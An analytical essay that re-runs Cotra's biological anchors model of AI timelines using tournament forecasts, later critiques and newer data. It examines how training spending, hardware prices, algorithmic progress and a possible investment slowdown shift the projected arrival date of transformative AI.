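The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were 80 superforecasters, who had strong records in earlier forecasting contests, and 89 experts on topics related to existential risk. Hadshar, working with the institute, derived Cotra's inputs indirectly from answers to three tournament questions about the price of computing power, the cost of the largest AI experiment, and the efficiency of training on ImageNet. Only 31 or 32 superforecasters answered each question.

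| | Cotra (2020) | Superforecasters' median | Most aggressive | Most conservative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLOP per dollar at the start | 4e17 | 7e17 | 1.5e18 | 3.6e17 |
| Hardware price halves every | 2.5 years | 4.1 years | 2.6 years | 7.5 years |
| Largest run at the start | $1 billion | $35 million | $70 million | $10 million |
| Spending doubles every | 2.5 years | 8.4 years | 6.7 years | 11.2 years |
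| Requirement halves every | 2–3.5 years | 1.6 years | 1.5 years | 3.4 years |
| Probability by 2030 | 8% | 3% | 6% | 1% |
| Probability by 2050 | 46% | 20% | 32% | 7% |
| Probability by 2100 | 78% | 60% | 71% | 31% |
| Median | 2052 | about 2090 | about 2065 | after 2100 |

Cotra's starting values are for 2025 and the tournament's are for 2024. The spending ceiling stayed at Cotra's 1% of GDP. The requirements distribution also stayed as Cotra had set it, because no tournament question covered it.

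The aggressive column combines the forecasters' 5th percentile for hardware prices with their 95th percentiles for spending and algorithmic efficiency, and the conservative column does the reverse. Hadshar treats the two as a 90% interval around the median estimate. The true interval is probably narrower, because the three inputs are unlikely to all reach their extremes together unless their errors are closely related.

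The superforecasters' median inputs also provide a rough check on the simplified reconstruction. With those inputs, it gives a 5% chance of arrival by 2030, a 16% chance by 2050 and a median arrival date of about 2085.

The experts' inputs were generally closer to Cotra's than the superforecasters' were, by around an order of magnitude, but most of the resulting probabilities were similar to the superforecasters'. The exception was the experts' most aggressive set of inputs, which gave 51% by 2050 and was the only tournament set to produce a higher probability than Cotra's.

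Some of the inputs only loosely match what the model needs. The hardware question was about retail prices, though large companies pay less, and it left out savings specific to machine learning, such as lower-precision arithmetic. On one team, five of the eight forecasters used an outdated Wikipedia table, so they predicted prices higher than those already available. The algorithmic forecasts covered only 2024 and 2030, and Hadshar extended their trend to 2100.

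Cotra's model gives about a 35% probability of TAI by 2070 with the superforecasters' inputs, but their own median probability was 3.75% in a survey at the end of the tournament. The survey defined TAI by a year in which the world economy grew by more than 15%. The superforecasters evidently doubted something else in the model too, such as the requirements distribution or the assumption that affordable computation leads to TAI.

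### How much of the delay comes from spending?

Hadshar attributes most of the change in output to the slower fall in hardware prices and the slower growth in spending, and names spending growth as the largest single driver. As a check by hand, the next table uses the previous table's inputs to split the gap in affordable compute between the tournament's median forecasts and Cotra's, in orders of magnitude (OOM). Like the substitution, it treats the tournament's starting values as values for 2025.

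| Source of the gap | 2030 | 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| Lower starting level of spending | −1.46 | −1.46 |
| Slower growth in spending | −0.42 | −1.81 |
| More FLOP per dollar at the start | +0.24 | +0.24 |
| Slower fall in hardware prices | −0.23 | −1.17 |
| Total | −1.87 | −4.20 |

For 2050, the arithmetic supports Hadshar, although the low starting level is a close second and has a larger effect than slow hardware progress. For 2030, the starting level matters more than three times as much as growth, because five years is too short for different growth rates to make a large difference.

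The aggressive column is better evidence that spending drives the result. Its hardware starts out nearly four times as cost-effective as Cotra's and improves almost as fast, and its algorithms improve faster, but its spending is lower. The probability of arrival by 2050 still falls from 46% to 32%, and the median arrival date is about 13 years later.

The outputs hardly changed when Hadshar lengthened the halving time in the tournament forecasts from 1.6 to 2.72 years, roughly as Cotra had slowed the ImageNet trend. The effect was small because the model limits how far algorithmic progress can reduce the requirement. Even at the slower rate, the requirement could fall by 3.3 orders of magnitude between 2020 and 2050, but four of the six anchors allow a reduction of only two or three.

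None of the tournament's spending paths comes near the 1% ceiling. On the median path, the largest run costs about $7.5 billion in 2090, when the ceiling is about $1.7 trillion. That path would reach the ceiling around 2190, and the aggressive path would reach it around 2135. If spending followed its path until it hit the ceiling, a ceiling of 0.01% of GDP would have given the same 2090 median. The tournament therefore tested the level and growth of spending, but it provides no evidence about how much the ceiling matters.

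In Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs*, the institute put the same spending and algorithmic forecasts into Epoch AI's Direct Approach model, which estimates the computation required from how language models improve with scale instead of from biology. Spending grows by 34% to 91% a year in Epoch AI's default inputs and by 6% to 11% in the superforecasters' inputs. With the superforecasters' inputs, the median arrival date moved from 2036 to 2065, and the probability of arrival by 2050 fell from 70% to 38%. With the experts' inputs, the median moved to 2052.

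Spending growth again had the largest effect, closely followed by algorithmic progress. The same ImageNet forecasts had opposite effects in the two models because they implied faster progress than Cotra's assumption but slower progress than Epoch AI's, which drew on more recent research.

### How did the spending forecasts fare?

GPT-4.5's final run cost about $390 million in 2024, by the central estimate given earlier. That is eleven times the superforecasters' median for 2024 and more than five times their aggressive figure. Cotra's path projected $250 million for that year. Her $1 billion for 2025 was too high, probably by a factor of two to four, but closer than the tournament's forecast. In 2022, after a market downturn hit technology companies, Cotra had become less confident that a run would cost $1 billion by 2025.

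The superforecasters' direct forecasts for 2030 were also too low. Their median for the largest run was $100 million and their 95th percentile was $250 million. One run in 2024 probably passed that higher figure, which they gave only a 5% chance of being exceeded by 2030. The spreadsheet used a lower figure for 2030, $53 million, because it applied a single doubling time of 8.4 years, fitted between 2024 and 2050. Using $100 million instead would have raised the 3% probability for 2030 by less than a percentage point.

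In their written reasoning, forecasters who gave low numbers typically multiplied the current cost by a modest factor, while those who gave high numbers started from company budgets or past megaprojects, as Cotra had. One team thought that training costs had stayed at around $10 million for several years. Others expected a shortage of text to keep language models small, or cheaper hardware to offset the desire for bigger models. A few suspected that recent spending was meant to show off and would soon stop.

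Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster who later co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, said of the forecasts that he was "honestly baffled how they could be so bad". Another commenter replied that they were low but not ridiculous, given that they came before ChatGPT and Microsoft's largest investment in OpenAI. Kokotajlo answered that Microsoft had already put $1 billion into OpenAI in 2019, roughly half of it as computing, and that GPT-3 had since persuaded many people that scaling worked.

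The same forecasters underestimated AI capabilities. The Forecasting Research Institute reports in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* that superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to the progress that occurred on four AI benchmarks, while experts in the field had given it 24.6%. Superforecasters had also given a 2.3% probability to AI reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which happened in July 2025. Across all 38 questions with known answers, the two groups were about equally accurate, so the superforecasters' underestimates of AI progress do not seem to come from a general lack of skill.

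The tournament's forecasters did better on algorithms. They expected the compute requirement to halve every 1.6 years, which means efficiency grows by a factor of 1.5 a year. That is the bottom of the range that seemed defensible earlier, and Cotra's rates are below that range. The tournament's 2090 median therefore depends mostly on the input its forecasters got most clearly wrong.

### Smaller changes to the spending schedule

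Hadshar later chose her own inputs, in a personal capacity. She thought Cotra's estimate of spending on the largest training run in 2025 was somewhat too high and the superforecasters' far too low. She chose $650 million, halfway between Cotra's best guess and the $300 million in Cotra's conservative version, and assumed spending would double every three years. She extrapolated a newer Epoch AI estimate of 4.2e18 FLOP per dollar to about 6e18 for 2025, and assumed the price of compute would halve every 2.6 years. She also shortened Cotra's algorithmic halving times by 35%, to between 1.3 and 2.3 years.

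These inputs give a 53% probability of transformative AI by 2050, against Cotra's 46%, even though both of Hadshar's spending figures are lower. By 2050 her slower spending path lowers affordable compute by about 0.4 orders of magnitude, but her hardware figures raise it by nearly 1.1. She did not adopt 53% as her own forecast because she had not formed a view on the requirements distribution and was wary of a model so sensitive to its assumptions.

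Hadshar also considered the megaprojects behind the 1% ceiling an upper bound, because a company could spend that much only if wealth became very concentrated. Her own median guess was lower. But on her spending path the largest run costs about 0.4% of GDP in 2050, so an abrupt ceiling above that level would not change the 53%.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, had made a similar objection in his 2020 summary of Cotra's draft for the *Alignment Newsletter*. He thought her reasoning gave an upper limit on what a developer might spend rather than an estimate of what one would spend. If a whole project costs ten times as much as its final training run, a $1 billion run means a $10 billion project. That was about 40% of Google's annual research budget at the time, or 10% of the budget over four years, which seemed to him remarkably high for something only five years away.

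Shah was right that $1 billion by 2025 was an optimistic schedule, and his ratio of ten closely matches OpenAI's in 2024, but he underestimated how much a developer would spend in total. OpenAI's projected spending on computing for research and training in 2025 was about $9 billion, close to the sum he had found hard to believe. However, the company spent most of its research computing on work other than final training runs.

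His version of the model had a median of about 2055. He lowered spending, but he also dropped the genome anchor and moved weight from the long-horizon anchor to the short and medium ones. The three-year difference from Cotra's median therefore does not measure the effect of spending, because it partly reflects changes that pull in opposite directions.

Another reader of the draft asked why the ceiling depended on one country's GDP, since multinational companies might draw on the whole world economy. That could allow two or three more doublings in spending, or four to six more years of growth at Cotra's pace. Cotra replied that she had considered using world output but would then have wanted a lower percentage, because global cooperation would be weaker than cooperation within something the size of a nation. On Cotra's path, spending reaches the 1% ceiling five to ten years before the published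 median of 2052, so the extra doublings would delay saturation and make the median somewhat earlier.

Cotra's sensitivity analysis gave 2040 as the most aggressive plausible median and 2080 as the most conservative. These dates come from changing many inputs together, so the 40-year range doesn't show the effect of spending alone. For example, her aggressive version puts 50% of the weight on the lifetime and short-horizon anchors combined, against 25% in her best guess. The tournament's date of 2090 is later than this range, and many current forecasts are earlier than it.

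### A rerun that left spending alone

In *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines* (2022), AI safety researcher Marius Hobbhahn moved the median arrival date from 2052 to 2036 without listing any change to spending. He set out to record all his disagreements with Cotra, whether they implied earlier or later dates. He ran a best-guess version and an aggressive version of the model, and gave a separate personal forecast that allowed for disruptions outside the model, such as wars and pandemics.

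| | Cotra | Best guess | Aggressive | Personal forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic halving time | 2–3.5 years | 1.3–1.6 years | 1–1.3 years | 1.3–1.6 years |
| Hardware doubling time | 2.5 years | 2.8 years | 2.5 years | 3 years |
| Model's computation relative to the brain | 10 times | 0.3 times | 0.1 times | 0.6 times |
| Weight on lifetime and short-horizon anchors | 25% | 34% | 56% | 40% |
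| Weight on genome and evolution anchors | 20% | 4% | 4% | 6% |
| Median | 2052 | 2036 | 2032 | 2041 |

The third row probably matters most. Cotra assumed that a transformative model would need ten times as much computation per second as the brain. Hobbhahn thought it might need less than the brain. He reasoned that human brains may have to be larger than an artificial system because people learn from little data and cannot learn in parallel.

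His best guess lowers the computation needed to run the model by 1.5 OOM, but the effect on training is larger. A smaller model has fewer parameters, and the number of data points grows roughly with the number of parameters to the power of 0.8. For the three horizon anchors, the training requirement therefore falls by:

1.5 + (0.8 × 1.5) = 2.7 OOM

That is a factor of about 500. Around the original median, growth in affordable compute and better algorithms close the gap by about 0.285 OOM a year, so at that pace the factor accounts for nine or ten of the sixteen years. This is only an approximation, because the pace varies between decades and the anchor weights also changed.

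Only one of Hobbhahn's changes made the dates later. He assumed slower hardware progress, but withdrew that change in 2023. He had relied on measurements at 32-bit precision, while AI developers use faster, less precise arithmetic. By 2023 he thought even his aggressive version was too conservative, and he put his median at 2030 or earlier.

He also thought the model was overconfident because it uses single fixed values for hardware and algorithmic progress. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* credits him with this point and suggests that using distributions for those inputs might have shown that algorithmic progress was crucial. The criticism applies equally to spending, which the model also treats as a single path. Cotra's and the superforecasters' starting values for spending differed by a factor of nearly 30.

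### Do the requirements outweigh everything else?

Kokotajlo told Hadshar that the tournament had left out the most important input. Replacing only Cotra's requirements distribution with one he found reasonable gave a median of around 2030. A more extreme distribution than Cotra's could push the date arbitrarily far into the future. He considered the tournament substitution a good exercise, but only practice for the real question.

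Hadshar agreed that the requirements distribution was more subjective than the other inputs and affected the result more. She wrote that the other inputs were negligible if one accepted Kokotajlo's view of the distribution. But with Cotra's distribution, the tournament's inputs moved the median arrival date from about 2050 to about 2090, which she called quite consequential.

Kokotajlo's claim is arithmetically sound but requires a very large change to the distribution of compute requirements. With Cotra's other inputs, a developer can afford 6.4e27 FLOP in 2030, and better algorithms have by then cut most requirements by 1 to 1.5 orders of magnitude. For the median arrival date to be 2030, the median requirement with 2020 algorithms must therefore be near 1e29 FLOP. In the reconstruction, the median of Cotra's combined distribution is near 1e35 FLOP, a million times higher. Changing the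 anchor weights is unlikely to be enough. Even if the short-horizon anchor received all the weight that the six anchors share, the reconstruction's median arrival date would be about 2037.

Kokotajlo had argued for a lower distribution when Cotra first shared the draft. She had reduced the probability of very low requirements because somebody would already have trained TAI if it took so little compute. He argued that the same kind of evidence counted against very high requirements, because deep learning was already more successful than one would expect if TAI were fifteen orders of magnitude away. He also thought GPT-3's results suggested that about four more orders of magnitude would produce something remarkable. Cotra told another reader with a similar view that people who expected a brain-sized GPT to be transformative should put more weight on the short horizon. She thought such a model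 could plausibly be transformative but probably wouldn't be, since she expected TAI to need training on longer tasks.

Even with Kokotajlo's distribution, the spending input would be more than a rounding error. Suppose that his median is 2030 and that only spending changes, to the superforecasters' path. The budget in 2030 is then $53 million instead of $4 billion, a loss of 1.88 OOM. Spending would add 0.036 OOM a year, hardware 0.120 and algorithms, at the short-horizon rate, about 0.100:

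1.88 ÷ (0.036 + 0.120 + 0.100) ≈ 7 years

Another commenter made the same point without numbers, and added that forecasters who shared Kokotajlo's view of the requirements would probably have predicted higher spending too. That seems right, because a company is more likely to pay for a huge run if it believes the run will produce something transformative. A forecast that combines low requirements with nearly flat spending is therefore hard to defend.

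Hadshar's reply is also right that anyone who accepts both Cotra's distribution and the tournament's forecasts must accept a delay of nearly four decades. But few people could accept those forecasts now, and Hadshar's own inputs, which use later data, make the date slightly earlier. Under Cotra's distribution, inputs other than the requirements can still move the date a long way, as faster algorithms without a ceiling did in the earlier ranking.

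The debate resumed in 2026 with *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, which argues that the choice of anchors made little difference, since the highest and lowest cancel out and using only a brain-sized model with a horizon of hours to days barely changes the result. A reply, *Contra Alexander's Half Defence of Bio Anchors*, objects that estimating the required computation was the hard part of the problem and that Cotra got it badly wrong. It adds that Kokotajlo improved the framework mainly by replacing the biological anchors with his own estimate.

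These positions are arithmetically compatible. The medium-horizon anchor's median, 3e34 FLOP, is close to that of the whole mixture, so dropping the other five anchors changes little. This agreement isn't evidence that 3e34 is correct, because all three horizon anchors share the same assumptions about model size and data requirements. An error in those assumptions would shift all three together, as Hobbhahn's shift of 2.7 orders of magnitude does. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* goes further and questions whether a distribution spanning more than 20 orders of magnitude should much reduce anyone's uncertainty about the date.

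## Does the effect of spending depend on the other inputs?

Freezing the largest training run at $1 billion delays the reconstruction's median by 22 years with Cotra's original inputs, but by less than two years if algorithms improve threefold a year without limit. The smaller figure depends on algorithms improving just as fast even if research spending also stops growing. If a freeze also slows research, the delay is about 11 to 16 years.

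### Changing the inputs together

The table gives the median arrival date for five spending paths under three assumptions about algorithms. Hardware stays on its original trend throughout. The middle case raises each of Cotra's algorithmic ceilings by a factor of 100.

| Spending path | Original algorithms | Threefold a year, ceilings raised 100-fold | Threefold a year, no ceilings |
|---|---|---|---|
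| Frozen at $1 billion | 2069 | 2052 | 2035 |
| Original growth, 1% ceiling | 2047 | 2039 | 2033 |
| 2.4 times a year, 0.1% ceiling | 2054 | 2039 | 2032 |
| 2.4 times a year, 1% ceiling | 2047 | 2032 | 2031 |
| 1% of GDP reached in 2030 | 2047 | 2032 | 2031 |

The rule for converting money into years explains why a freeze matters so much less in the last column. With the original inputs, a freeze loses 2.67 OOM by 2047, and only cheaper hardware makes up for it. With fast algorithms and no ceilings, the median comes in 2033, when the original path has reached only $10 billion. A freeze then loses 1.0 OOM, and algorithms help to make it up:

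1.0 ÷ (0.120 + 0.477) = 1.7 years

Early saturation left the original median unchanged, but it now brings the median forward by about two and a half years, to late 2030. The original spending path is still far below the ceiling in 2033, so reaching 1% of GDP in 2030 adds 1.49 OOM.

The middle column shows that the effect of spending doesn't simply shrink as algorithms get better. A freeze delays the median by 14 years, and early saturation brings it forward by six. Algorithmic progress reaches its higher limit by 2035, so after that only hardware progress can make up for a small budget. The median also comes before the original spending path reaches 1% of GDP, so extra money still brings it forward.

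Better hardware can have the same effect. With threefold algorithmic progress, the original algorithmic ceilings and the updated hardware figures (2e18 FLOP per dollar in 2025, growing 49% a year), the median is 2041 on the original spending path and 2037 if spending grows by a factor of 2.4 each year. Changing spending alone had not moved the median. If the algorithmic ceilings are removed as well, the median is mid-2030.

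The spending ceiling matters least when algorithms improve quickly and without limit. On the original spending path, the ceiling would delay the 2033 median only if it were below about 0.03% of GDP. If spending grows 2.4 times a year, lowering the ceiling from 1% to 0.1% delays the median by one year, and raising it from 1% to 3% has no effect.

Near-term probabilities, though, become more sensitive to spending when algorithms improve faster. With the original algorithms, the probability of arrival by 2030 rises from 6% with frozen spending to 17% with early saturation. With threefold algorithmic progress and no ceilings, it rises from 25% to 46%. By then, better algorithms have lowered the requirement for the medium-horizon anchor, which has the most weight, enough that a very large budget could meet it.

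### A freeze that also slows research

In Cotra's model, algorithmic progress happens at a fixed rate regardless of spending. But researchers find better algorithms by running experiments, which require computing power.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, use a standard economic model of research to connect the two. If A is the efficiency of algorithms and E is the computing used for experiments, then:

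yearly improvement in A ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here λ measures how much extra experiments help, and β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as old ones are used up. Over time, the growth rate of A settles at λ/β times the growth rate of E. The cited estimate of that ratio for OpenAI is about 0.95, so algorithms improve almost as fast as research computing grows.

At that ratio, threefold yearly gains require research computing to grow about 3.2 times a year. Hardware contributes a factor of 1.3 to 1.5, so research spending has to grow 2.1 to 2.4 times a year. Anthropic's computing bill in the third quarter of 2026, with 60% assigned to research and training, came to about $19 billion a year in 2020 dollars. If it grew 2.1 to 2.4 times a year, it would pass 1% of US GDP around 2030. In this model, it therefore makes little sense to combine threefold algorithmic progress with decades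 of flat research budgets.

If research spending freezes in 2026 along with spending on the largest run, research computing grows only as fast as hardware improves, at 0.12 OOM a year, and algorithmic progress slows from 0.477 OOM a year to 0.114. Without algorithmic ceilings, the reconstruction's median arrival date is then 2049 instead of 2035.

That is probably too pessimistic, because research wouldn't slow down immediately. A commenter on *Slowdown After 2028*, an essay on the limits of computing growth, guessed that if companies stopped adding computing and staff, the rate of algorithmic progress would take two or three years to halve. If the threefold rate continues until 2029 and the slowdown begins then, the median is 2044. Either way, the delay is much longer than the 1.7 years the table implies.

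Which date applies depends on why the largest training run stops growing. If a developer keeps raising its research budget without training larger models, as OpenAI did with GPT-5, algorithmic progress need not slow, and the 2035 date applies. If investors withdraw, research and training both shrink, and 2044 to 2049 is more realistic.

The evidence for the link has an important gap because it doesn't test whether algorithmic progress slows when researchers run fewer experiments. Whitfill and colleagues tested part of their model on two families of language models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members use the same algorithms but different amounts of training computation. On a logarithmic scale, the length of task a model can handle rose roughly in a straight line with training computation, which supports their assumption about training.

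They also assume that computing is the only thing holding research back, which rules out a takeoff driven by software alone. Adding human researchers to the model changes little, since halving the growth of computing would cut the growth in task length by about 45% instead of 50%. Adding AI researchers, whose numbers could grow very fast, would change the result much more.

### Spending more can raise the price

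The model multiplies dollars by FLOP per dollar, as though a larger budget didn't raise prices. When many companies want the same chips, some of the extra money goes to higher prices instead of more computing. Anthropic's costly short-term contracts in 2026 are one example.

A forecast revision from November 2026 gives a rough idea of how large this effect could be. SemiAnalysis, a chip industry research firm, cut its forecast of world spending on AI chips in 2030 from $1.53 trillion to $923 billion, according to 钛媒体's *机构：将2028年全球AI加速器资本支出预期由1.04万亿美元下调至7580亿美元，降幅高达28%*. But it cut expected shipments for 2026 to 2030 by only 17%. *SemiAnalysis Slashes AI Accelerator Outlook* (456X Semi-AI, 2026) attributes most of the cut in forecast spending to falling prices, including lower profit margins at Nvidia.

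If the 17% cut applied to 2030 alone, spending would fall by 0.22 OOM and the number of chips by 0.08 OOM, a little over a third as much. If extra spending also bought extra compute in that proportion, early saturation would add about 0.7 OOM of affordable compute in 2030 instead of 1.85. With the original algorithms, this would raise the probability of arrival by 2030 to 11% instead of 17%.

This is only an illustration, because the two cuts cover different periods, both are forecasts, and some of the price fall may reflect less powerful chips. Even so, the reconstruction overstates the effect of a rapid rise in spending if chip factories can't keep up, and of a fall in spending if chipmakers respond by cutting prices.

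A single developer can also increase its computing by taking it from others. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025, and that the leading developers together probably used less than half. A developer with OpenAI's share that somehow obtained all of the world's AI computing would multiply its own by seven to ten. After that, its computing could grow only as fast as the world's supply.

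### Longer runs and slower construction

Developers have made training runs larger partly by running them for longer. A longer run costs more in the biological anchors model, but it doesn't need a larger cluster of chips. Epoch AI finds that the length of the largest language-model runs has grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020, and that longer runs account for about a third of the growth in training computation since 2018.

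This can't continue for long. A developer who starts early gets more months of computing before a given release date, but has to use older chips and older algorithms. If hardware and algorithms together improve at a continuous rate g, a run of length T yields computation worth:

T × e^(−gT)

This is largest when T = 1/g. If algorithms improve threefold a year and hardware 1.35-fold, g is 1.40 and the best run length is 0.71 years, or 8.6 months, which matches Epoch AI's figure. On the current trend, runs would reach this length in about May 2027, with an uncertainty range of 2025 to 2029.

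If spending on the largest run grows by a factor of 2.4 a year and longer runs account for a factor of 1.4, larger clusters or more expensive computing account for the remaining factor of about 1.7. If runs stop getting longer in 2027 and nothing else speeds up, the largest run in 2030 costs $12 billion instead of $33 billion. With the original algorithms, the probability of arrival by 2030 is then 10% instead of 12%. Developers could avoid this slowdown by adding chips faster.

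Faster algorithmic progress shortens the optimal training run. If algorithms improved ninefold a year, the optimal length would be under five months, and GPT-4.5's run already took three to five months. Faster progress can therefore reduce what a sensible developer spends on a run, an effect that the biological anchors model leaves out.

Larger clusters, meanwhile, take longer to build. Epoch AI compares the delay between planning an investment and being able to use it at different scales:

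| Investment in computing | What the developer needs | Typical delay |
|---|---|---|
| Under $30 million | Rented chips | Almost none |
| $30 million to $1 billion | Purchased chips | About six months |
| $3 billion | A data centre | 1–2 years |
| $10–30 billion | A very large data centre or power plant | 2–3 years |
| $30 billion | Major upgrades to a chip factory | 2 years |
| $300 billion | A new advanced chip factory | 4–5 years |

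The delay grows by roughly a year for each tenfold increase. Investors usually want to see what one generation of AI earns before paying for the next, so a longer delay slows the cycle. In 2025, OpenAI had about $15 billion worth of computing, and that figure was growing 2.2 times a year. On that trend a trillion-dollar cluster would exist around 2030, but Epoch AI expects the longer delays to push it back to around 2035.

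This makes early saturation look doubtful. A $1 trillion cluster that lasted five years would provide about $150 billion of computing in nine months, roughly half of the $282 billion run that early saturation requires in 2030. A company following the usual cycle would be several years late. The earlier estimate for a national AI project is more favourable, but it depends on government backing.

The delay matters less for the next few years than it might appear, because it applies to all of a developer's computing, and a developer can give a larger share of that to the final run. In 2025, Epoch AI thought that shift could keep training computation growing fivefold a year for another year or two. Construction can also go faster than usual. xAI built its Colossus data centre in 122 days, though a project of that scale typically takes up to two years.

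### AI that pays for its own growth

Useful AI brings in revenue, which pays for more computing. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd estimates that leading developers' revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2 times in 2024, 4.7 times in 2025 and at an annualised rate of 8 times in early 2026. If that growth had continued, computing budgets could have risen far faster than 2.4 times a year without investors becoming more generous.

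By November, expectations had fallen. EconoTimes' *SemiAnalysis Cuts 2030 AI Accelerator Spending Forecast to $923 Billion* (2026) gives several reasons for the cut, including slower growth in new recurring revenue at the leading developers, tighter financing, and delays to 5.8 gigawatts of American data centres. The same link between revenue and spending can therefore also slow spending. A spending path that grows at a constant rate up to a ceiling leaves out both possibilities.

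AI can also do some of the research itself. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks studying this at Anthropic, with access to internal data. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before on well-defined tasks. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR also found that faster growth in training computation doesn't explain the change, and it tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance.

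The size of the acceleration is uncertain. Different ways of analysing the benchmarks give values from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and including other developers' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, so outsiders can't check the central conclusion.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out what a doubling in the pace of AI progress would imply. Progress depends on both training computation and algorithms, so if only algorithms have sped up, they must be improving perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast as before for overall progress to double. Researchers also need computing for their experiments, so their work must have sped up even more. Cotra guesses about tenfold, allowing for ideas getting harder to find.

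If algorithmic progress in the reconstruction is threefold per year up to 2026, and its logarithmic rate is 2.5 to 3 times as high from then on, the median arrival date falls in 2029, even on the original spending path. This assumes no ceilings on algorithmic progress. Freezing spending on the largest training run at $1 billion delays the median by four or five months. If METR's finding holds for the abilities that matter for transformative AI, the spending schedule for final training runs hardly affects the median any more.

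Spending on research is a different matter. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become more productive will buy more computing for them, and that counting this brings AI's own share of the acceleration below 50%. He uses a formula from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

pace of software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research computing^0.45

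With this formula, a tenfold cut in research computing slows software progress by about 65%. Labour would have to become 6.6 times as productive to make up for it, which is less than the tenfold gain Cotra guessed. So AI-assisted research could offset a large cut, but the cut would still remove most of the acceleration that such research would otherwise bring.

Tadepalli's objection is stronger as a warning about the future than as an explanation of why progress sped up. Anthropic's total computing bill was already growing about fourfold a year before the acceleration, so continued growth at that rate can't explain the change of pace unless research computing grew faster than the total. However, the faster pace may not last if research computing stops growing.

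### What a model with feedback does

Tom Davidson's 2023 takeoff model includes several of these links. In it, AI gradually automates more of the economy and of AI research. Once AI can do about 6% of economic tasks, investors notice and put much more money into chips and research. The new investment and the automated research then speed up progress in hardware and algorithms, which produces better AI.

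In John Crox's 2025 update, newer input trends alone moved the projected date of full automation from 2040 to late 2034. The update also assumed that AI systems of 2024 could already do about 2.5% of AI research tasks, which lowered the computation needed for full automation with 2022 algorithms from 1e36 to 2e32 FLOP. This change alone moved the date to 2032, and both changes together moved it to late 2028.

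The two changes bring the date forward by about six and eight years separately, but by less than twelve together. In the bio anchors reconstruction, by contrast, faster algorithms and the removal of their ceilings had much more effect together than separately. When two changes each bring the date closer, each leaves less time for the other to have an effect, unless one removes a limit on the other.

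The update also includes a small test of spending in a model with feedback. Raising the growth of world spending on chips from 19% to 40% a year, once investors have noticed AI's potential, brought takeoff forward by only about four months. The faster growth began when AI was already close to automating research.

Its scenarios include a slowdown because of cost. The data centres for the leading models would cost hundreds of billions of dollars around 2030, and serving users would cost about as much again, for a total approaching $1 trillion. Investors seemed unlikely to pay that unless general AI looked very close. The central scenario therefore reduces the growth of training computation from about fourfold a year to 2.5-fold by 2030, and slows algorithmic progress by half as much. It still reaches full automation by 2030 without help from AI researchers. Their help brings the date forward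 by one to two years.

The update assumed that a single training run might use about half of a developer's computing budget, but its author later acknowledged that GPT-4.5's run took only about 5% of OpenAI's. This makes the training runs themselves easier to afford, but it also means the model can't show whether a company could pay for everything else it needs.

### If spending stops growing around 2028

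Several forecasters expect the investment boom to level off soon. *算力狂欢的“倒计时”，投行测算AI资本开支拐点渐近* (文, 2026) reports that JPMorgan expects AI capital spending to nearly double to $1.4 trillion in 2027 and then grow very little from early 2028. Morgan Stanley expects growth at cloud companies to drop to 12% in 2028, and Capital Economics expects AI investment to fall by about 10%.

The amount of computing hardware in use would keep growing for a while after investment levelled off. If hardware lasts five years, an industry that buys $1.4 trillion of it every year will eventually have $7 trillion worth. Purchases from 2025 to 2027 come to about $2.5 trillion on these figures, so the total in use could still nearly triple.

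*Slowdown After 2028* estimates how training computation would grow once budgets stop rising. The computing power of the largest training systems was growing by a factor of about 3.55 a year between 2022 and 2026, partly because their cost was rising by a factor of 2.35 a year. At that pace, a system would cost $140 billion in 2028 and $770 billion in 2030. According to the essay, the first figure is just about plausible, but the second is not unless AI has become far more valuable by then. Once budgets stop growing, computing power would increase only through better hardware, by a factor of about 1.4 a year. Training computation would grow 2,000-fold from 2022 to 2028, but the next 2,000-fold increase would take until about 2050.

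One commenter thought this exaggerated the slowdown. He counted chip production and chip performance separately and expected growth by a factor of about 1.56 a year. At that rate, the second 2,000-fold increase would take 17 years instead of 22, which is still far longer than the first.

Whitfill and colleagues estimate how a slowdown in computing growth would affect AI's abilities. They use METR's time horizon, which is the time a skilled person needs for the longest software tasks that AI can complete with a given reliability. OpenAI projected that its computing would grow at close to the historical rate until about 2028 and more slowly after that. On that path, AI would complete month-long tasks with 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029. For 80% reliability, the delay would be seven years.

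The delay is longer for harder tasks because more of the progress towards them happens after the slowdown begins. It would also be longer if extra computation brought diminishing returns, in which case AI would reach 50% reliability on week-long tasks seven years late instead of two.

These dates may already be too late, because they continue a trend in which the time horizon doubled every seven months. *METR Time Horizons* reports that a later update found a doubling time of about three and a half months among more recent models. On a faster trend, AI gets further before growth in computing slows, so the slowdown should delay any given milestone by less.

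Others doubt that a slowdown will come before 2030, or that it would matter much. Epoch AI's *AI 2030* argues that training computation, investment, data, hardware and energy can all keep growing at their recent rates until then, though it counts a change in investor sentiment among the most credible risks. METR found no bottleneck that would obviously prevent research from speeding up further in the near term. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) takes this as a sign that AI could be improving itself with little human help within a year, but notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

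The reconstruction shows how much depends on the response of research. Suppose that the largest run grows 2.4 times a year until 2028, reaches $5.8 billion and stays there. The probability of arrival by 2030 is then 8% with the original algorithms, the same as in Cotra's forecast. The median depends almost entirely on algorithms:

| Algorithms | Median if spending stops growing in 2028 |
|---|---|
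| Original pace and ceilings | Early 2060s |
| Threefold a year, no ceilings, slowing when research computing does | 2038 to about 2042 |
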